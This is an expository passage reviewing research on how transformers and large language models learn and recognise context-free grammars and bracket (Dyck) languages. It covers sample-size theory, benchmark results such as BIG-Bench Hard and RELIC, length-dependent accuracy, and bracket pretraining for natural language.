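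In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on deep synthetic context-free grammars. Probes of the activations could recover which nonterminals had generated the parts of a string. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) cite this work as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm. They add that the work does not explain how a network learns to do so or how many examples it needs.

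One account starts from grammars with L levels and v symbols at each level. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols of the next level, according to randomly chosen rules. The network receives only the finished string, with no markers showing where its parts begin and end, and has to identify the symbol at the top of the tree.

A learner can discover the hidden levels from the correlations between pairs of neighbouring symbols and the top symbol. Suppose a nonterminal X can produce either `ab` or `cd`. The choice between them doesn't depend on anything higher in the tree, so both pairs have the same correlation with the top symbol. The learner can group pairs with matching correlations, replace each group with a new symbol, and repeat this one level up.

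Two neighbouring symbols may also come from different parents or belong to a group of three. Parley and colleagues prove that with a large enough vocabulary, true pairs can be distinguished from these accidental ones. To find the groups of three, their algorithm first subtracts the correlations due to the pairs inside them.

The number of training strings needed is set by the weakest correlation that the learner has to detect. If expansions into two and three symbols are equally likely, it is proportional to

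$$8^{L-1}\, v\, m_3\, m_2^{\,L-1}$$

where $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules for each nonterminal. With three levels, 16 symbols, 4 two-symbol rules and 64 three-symbol rules, the expression comes to about one million. Doubling the vocabulary, while keeping the same share of possible pairs and triples in use, multiplies it by 32.

Parley and colleagues tested the formula on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all along the string, and on transformers. When they divided the number of training strings by the predicted requirement, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided. Transformers followed the same scaling as the convolutional networks in grammars with two and three levels, but needed more examples with three levels. A network designed around the two- and three-way branching needed far fewer.

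This evidence is about how much data the networks need, so it supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly. Parley and colleagues argue that a learner that did not reconstruct the tree would need far more examples, but they did not use interventions to check whether the trained networks form these groups. They also leave open how ordinary training would carry out every step of their algorithm. The theory doesn't yet cover bracket languages. It requires every symbol in the finished string to be the same number of levels below the top of the tree, but Dyck grammars apply the same rule inside itself, which places brackets at different depths.

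## Grammar tests of large language models

Each network in the previous sections learned one artificial language from thousands of its strings. A large language model is also a transformer, but its developers train it to predict text from web pages, books and program code, and then to follow instructions. A tester describes the bracket task in a written prompt and scores the reply. The model's weights don't change during the test, so it has to apply what it learned from other text.

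### What changes with a prompt

Before a language model receives text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary and are often longer than one character. Many vocabularies have single tokens for combinations such as `()` and `))`, which are common in code. The six brackets of `([]{})` may therefore reach the model as three or four tokens, some of which close one bracket and open another. Testers can largely prevent this by putting spaces between the brackets.

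Large language models are also trained on a great deal of correctly nested code, and on explanations of how to check brackets with a stack. A correct answer therefore shows at most that the model can apply a known method accurately to a new string, not that it discovered the rule.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The written text can serve as a stack if the model rewrites the list of open brackets after every symbol. Each list follows from the previous list and one new symbol, so no step depends on a distant bracket. The limits that come from having a fixed number of layers no longer apply, because the model runs all its layers again for every token it writes. With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

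The drawback of copying out the whole stack after every symbol is that the record gets long. For n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, it contains n² brackets in total, or 62,500 for a string of 500 brackets. A shorter record gives only the depth next to each bracket. This is enough to find the top of the stack, and Yao and colleagues' transformer finds it this way.

A model that can run programs doesn't need either record, because it can write a few lines of code that use a stack, run them and copy the result. A test that allows this measures programming ability, and the length of the string hardly matters. In the experiments below, the models answered a prompt in writing and could not run code.

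### Early scores on completing brackets

The best-known bracket test for language models is the Dyck task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published in 2022. The model receives the beginning of a string with four bracket types and must supply all the missing closing brackets, as in Yu and colleagues' completion task.

In the 2022 tests, OpenAI's Codex completed about 47 per cent of the strings correctly when it answered directly and about 57 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Google's PaLM scored about 28 per cent either way. By early 2025 the best models were close to perfect on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. A harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaced the Dyck task with one in which the model has to find the first mistake in a step-by-step attempt to solve a bracket problem.

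### Checking up to 500 brackets

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with length in five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek made these models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate its reasoning model R1, and released them in January 2025. The test dates from September 2026 but does not cover that year's best models.

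In the recognition task, the prompt asked whether the brackets in a string with three bracket types were "properly closed and nested", and the model had to write out its reasoning before answering True or False. The test used 100 strings at each of twelve lengths from 2 to 500 brackets. The researchers stopped any reply that reached 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if the reasoning was unfinished.

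They described the decline with the formula

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where p(n) is the chance of a correct answer for n brackets, $p_0$ the starting value and $p_\infty$ the level that accuracy approaches on very long strings. The number ν sets the speed of the decline. Every ν additional brackets reduce the remaining distance to $p_\infty$ to 37 per cent of what it was. If a model starts at 100 per cent, approaches 50 per cent and has a ν of 45, its accuracy is about 66 per cent at 50 brackets and 55 per cent at 100.

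Laber and colleagues fitted the formula in two ways, either with one value of $p_\infty$ for all five models or with a separate value for each. The results below are for the recommended setting of the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token:

| Size of model | ν with a shared final level | ν with separate final levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 32 | 27 |
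| 7 billion | 62 | 42 |
| 14 billion | 390 | 39 |
| 32 billion | 302 | 45 |
| 70 billion | 362 | 34 |

In the column with a shared level, the larger models seem to handle strings about ten times as long as the smallest model can, but in the column with separate levels, model size makes little difference. The version with separate levels predicted results left out of the fit much better, so it deserves more weight.

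Laber and colleagues conclude from their four tasks, which also included addition, that the manageable problem size grows with model size, though more slowly. The evidence for this is weak for brackets. In the better-fitting version, ν grows as model size to the power 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.30. At the two other temperatures the power was 0.26 and 0.28. The models differed most clearly on long strings, where the larger ones' accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, while the smaller ones' fell towards zero because they often gave no answer.

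Longer strings were also more deeply nested in this test. The generator opened a bracket with probability 0.6 and closed one with probability 0.4 until opening brackets made up half the string's full length, and then it closed whatever was still open. Depth grew by about 0.2 per symbol until that point. A string of 500 brackets reached its limit of 250 opening brackets after about 417 symbols, at a depth of about 83. The experiment therefore can't show whether length, depth or both caused the decline.

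### An easy way to spot the incorrect strings

Half of the strings were incorrect. The generator made each of these by deleting one bracket from a correct string, so they all had an odd number of brackets. A model could therefore classify every string correctly by checking whether the number of brackets was odd or even, without matching any brackets.

Laber and colleagues looked for signs of this shortcut by counting the replies that contained the word "stack". The word was common in replies from every model and appeared in almost all replies from the larger ones. The individual replies they read also suggested the stack method. The models plausibly attempted this method, but a reply can contain the word even if the model reached its answer another way.

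The fall in accuracy on longer strings does not rule out the counting shortcut either. The same models also became less accurate with length when asked whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even or odd number of ones. A model that tried to count brackets might have failed on long strings in much the same way. Incorrect strings with two closing brackets swapped, such as `([]{)}`, would have been a better check.

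By the fitted curves, correct replies took about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for 118 brackets and roughly 9,000 to 14,000 for 500, so doubling the number of brackets made replies only about 50% longer. Copying out the full stack after every symbol would take about 21,000 brackets for a typical string of 500, so the models were probably using a shorter record or skipping steps. This evidence is weakest for the longest strings, because about half of the answers there would be correct by chance and the average length therefore includes many replies in which the method had failed.

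### Listing every legal next symbol

In October 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reported a harder test, legal-next-symbol prediction, for five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt explained the rules, gave three solved examples with 12 bracket pairs each, and presented a new string. The model had to return one list of legal next symbols for each prefix of that string, from the empty prefix to the whole string.

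The prompt replaced bracket shapes with numbered labels and separated the symbols with spaces. This reduced token merging but made the strings look less like ordinary code.

The main experiment switched reasoning off, but the models still had to write a long answer and could use the earlier lists in it. The correct list after a closing bracket is the same as the list just before the matching opening bracket. In `([])`, for example, the list after `([]` repeats the list after `(`. A model could therefore copy an earlier list, but it would have to match the brackets to find the right one.

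A string of 128 pairs requires 257 lists. In Dyck-2 without a depth limit, each list has three entries, so the full answer has 771. One wrong entry or missing list makes the whole answer wrong. A model passed if at least 90 per cent of its answers were completely right. If errors in different lists were independent, a model would need to get 99.96 per cent of the lists right to pass.

No model passed Dyck-1 or Dyck-2 at 128 pairs, whether depth was unlimited or limited to 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash was not tested on Dyck-2 with limited depth. Some replies hit the token limit, but only at lengths where accuracy was already close to zero.

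The small transformers trained from scratch learned both bounded languages at 256 pairs, so the transformer architecture alone can't explain the pretrained models' failure. Small trained transformers could also decide whether at least half of a long string's symbols were ones and return the symbol at a given position. The pretrained models failed at both tasks when they answered without reasoning.

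With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size, but still not the Dyck tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes the answer format as the likely cause. GPT-5's failure at adding binary numbers gives this explanation some support, because the answer has up to 129 digits and every digit has to be right. However, GPT-5 also failed a task with a one-digit answer, checking whether three given positions in a string all contained a 1.

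The experimenters could test whether the format was responsible by giving GPT-5 the same prefixes and asking for only the last list. The model would still have to find the top of the stack, but not keep 257 lists in order. If it succeeded, the original result would mainly reflect difficulty with long, exact answers. Laber and colleagues' True-or-False task avoids long answers, but they tested different models, so comparing the two experiments can't settle the question.

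The pretrained models' results are also a poor test of the seven theories of transformers, because the models passed only two of the 17 tasks. Predicting failure on every task would have been correct for 15 of them, while the predictions of C-RASP were correct for 12, those of the star-free account for 11, and those of TC⁰ and MPC for 4 each.

### A new grammar in every prompt

When a test uses familiar brackets, it is hard to know whether a model is following the rules in the prompt or rules it learned earlier. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating a new context-free grammar at random and putting all its rules in the prompt, along with one string. The model must determine whether the grammar generates the string.

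Each rule replaces a nonterminal by two nonterminals or by a single terminal. One grammar included these rules, among others:

```
S   → NT5 NT2
NT5 → NT0 NT5
NT5 → t23
NT0 → t30
NT0 → t24
NT2 → t4
```

GPT-4.1 mini solved the case of `t30 t24 t24 t23 t4` by trying the possible places to divide the string between NT5 and NT2. It assigned the first four symbols to NT5, applying the second rule three times to produce `t30 t24 t24` and the third rule to produce `t23`. NT2 produced the last symbol, `t4`.

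Without brackets to mark the parts of the string, the model may have to reject many possible divisions before it can answer "no".

The standard parsing method checks every rule against every way of dividing each part of the string in two. A string of five symbols has 20 such divisions, and a string of 50 has 20,825. With 500 rules, the number of checks rises from 10,000 to more than 10 million. A parser on an ordinary computer can handle that, but a model could not write out so many steps. The model could skip many of them by considering only rules that match the string, but it would still need to search systematically.

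The benchmark contained 200 grammars, with fewer than 500 rules of either kind, and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Petty and colleagues aimed for ten correct and ten incorrect strings at each length. They gave correct and incorrect strings equal weight in the score, so guessing would earn 50 per cent:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
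| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion weights | 47.9% |

The OpenAI models were tested between 14 April and 1 May 2025, so the table can't show how models from late 2026 would score.

Accuracy fell as the grammars grew, and was at or below chance for every model when the number of rules with two nonterminals approached 500. It also fell as the strings got longer, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. An average over the whole benchmark therefore combines good results on small problems with results no better than chance on large ones.

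Some of the errors came from models tending to give one answer. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings at every length. A model that always gives the same answer gets only one of the two classes right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent.

The incorrect strings were fairly easy to identify, because the generator chose their symbols at random and a parser removed any that happened to be correct. Petty and colleagues also released a program that makes near-misses by editing correct strings, but they did not use these in the reported test. As with brackets, such strings would probably lower the scores.

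### When the reasoning gets shorter

A correct search should take more steps as the string grows. The models wrote more tokens at first, but the number peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the allowed maximum, and then fell. This happened even with o3 and o4-mini, which can produce long chains of thought.

To see what had changed, Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. The classification separated attempts to derive the string or prove that no derivation exists from arguments based on superficial features, such as the string's length. The share of attempted derivations or proofs peaked on short strings and then dropped, at about the same lengths as the token count did. People who checked a sample agreed reasonably well with GPT-5's classifications, but the categories describe only the kind of argument, so an attempted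 derivation could still contain mistakes.

OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. A more efficient search could also shorten replies, although the fall in accuracy makes that less likely.

Fine-tuning (further training of the weights on examples of the task) did not improve the accuracy of the two small Gemma models. Each example consisted of a grammar, a string and the right answer, without the steps in between. Examples that include the derivation might work better, but the experiment did not test them.

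Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Reasoning Core*, used grammar parsing as a source of training material. Their program generates new grammars and other formal problems, checks the answers automatically and rewards the model for correct ones. A single number sets the difficulty, partly by changing the minimum and maximum depth of what the program generates. In a first test, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort attempted 200 easy and 200 hard problems of each kind, without training on them. Lacombe and colleagues reported that all the tasks were challenging and most were harder at the higher setting. They did not yet test whether training on grammars improves other kinds of reasoning.

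### Learning a grammar from examples

A prompt can also contain strings from a language without its rules, so that the model has to infer the pattern from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares this with fine-tuning on the same strings, using 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights.

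One test of whether a language model has learned a grammar compares the probabilities it assigns to correct strings and to incorrect strings made by adding, deleting or replacing one symbol. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct string gets a higher probability than every incorrect one.

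Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512 strings, raised every model's score above 0.99. Scores from in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer or larger models did not always score higher. For example, the Mistral model with 7 billion weights outscored the one with 12 billion.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote strings from the same grammar with digits, Latin letters or tokens that were rare in the models' pretraining data. The choice of symbols made a large difference to in-context learning, which was worst with the rare tokens, but fine-tuning was much less sensitive to it. A prompted model can therefore do badly on a grammar because of the symbols used to write it. Bracket tests that use unusual labels could have the same problem.

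High scores on these grammars are not evidence that a model uses a stack. In the grammar that Ghosh and colleagues print in full, each nonterminal produces only symbols from lower levels, so the grammar has no recursion. Its strings are 30 to 72 symbols long, with about 34 billion possible derivations. A model could not memorise that many, but the language is still finite and therefore regular. The model has to learn which blocks can follow one another at five levels, but it does not have to track nesting of unlimited depth.

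Ghosh and colleagues had the models learn one language and then tested them on five others, which differed from it in one to five rules. The fine-tuned models also lost their advantage on these languages, performing about as well as the prompted models, and both did well only on the closest language.

Fine-tuning can also make a model remember individual strings. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) counts a string as memorised if the model predicts it better than it could have by learning from all the other strings. In the experiments, models had already memorised some training strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones. A good result on the training strings is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the grammar, which is why the comparison with in-context learning used new strings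 for testing.

### From brackets to sentences

Researchers have also asked whether training on brackets helps a model learn human language. In *Injecting Structural Hints* (2023), Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky first trained transformers on artificial languages, then on English, Japanese or Basque. One artificial language had properly nested pairs of symbols, and another had pairs that could cross, as in Shuffle-Dyck. The models trained first on crossing pairs predicted human language better than those trained first on nested pairs.

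*Between Circuits and Chomsky* found a similar advantage in 2025. It compared models trained briefly on Dyck-1, Dyck-k, Shuffle-Dyck or strings written twice in a row before training on ordinary text. Shuffle-Dyck gave the best results. For a model with one billion weights and about 1.6 billion tokens of text, starting with Shuffle-Dyck gave the same prediction quality with a third fewer tokens in total, and better results on tests of English grammar.

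The experiment tested two ideas about which languages would help most. The first was that the language should contain dependencies like those in human sentences, and the second was that it should be easy for a transformer to represent. Shuffle-Dyck meets both conditions, but Dyck-k with two or more bracket types meets only the first, because C-RASP can't express it. The results clearly supported the first idea but only modestly supported the second.

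These experiments suggest that training on paired symbols is useful, but the benefit does not depend on learning a stack, since Shuffle-Dyck requires only counters. The models may be learning something more general, such as how to use attention to connect distant symbols. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* found some evidence for this, since attention heads that developed during the bracket training remained important for the later grammar tests.

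Other experiments test nesting directly in sentences. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models choose the right verb forms when one clause is inside another. In a simple case, such as "The keys that the man holds are here", the inner subject and verb are next to each other. In a harder version, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are here", the inner subject and verb are also separated.

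The models were almost perfect when the inner subject and verb were close together. With three more words between them, accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance. Both versions of the sentence have the same depth of nesting, so a lack of stack space can't explain the difference. In the longer version, the noun nearest to the verb differs in number from the subject, and the models may have made the verb agree with that noun instead.

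Andrew Lampinen showed later in 2022 that the result also depends on how the experimenter presents the sentences. The people in the earlier studies had received instructions and practice, while the models saw each test sentence without any introduction. When Lampinen put a few correct nested sentences before the test sentence, large models did better than the people had and handled deeper nesting than the human studies had tested. The original failures therefore don't establish the limit of what those models could do with nested sentences.
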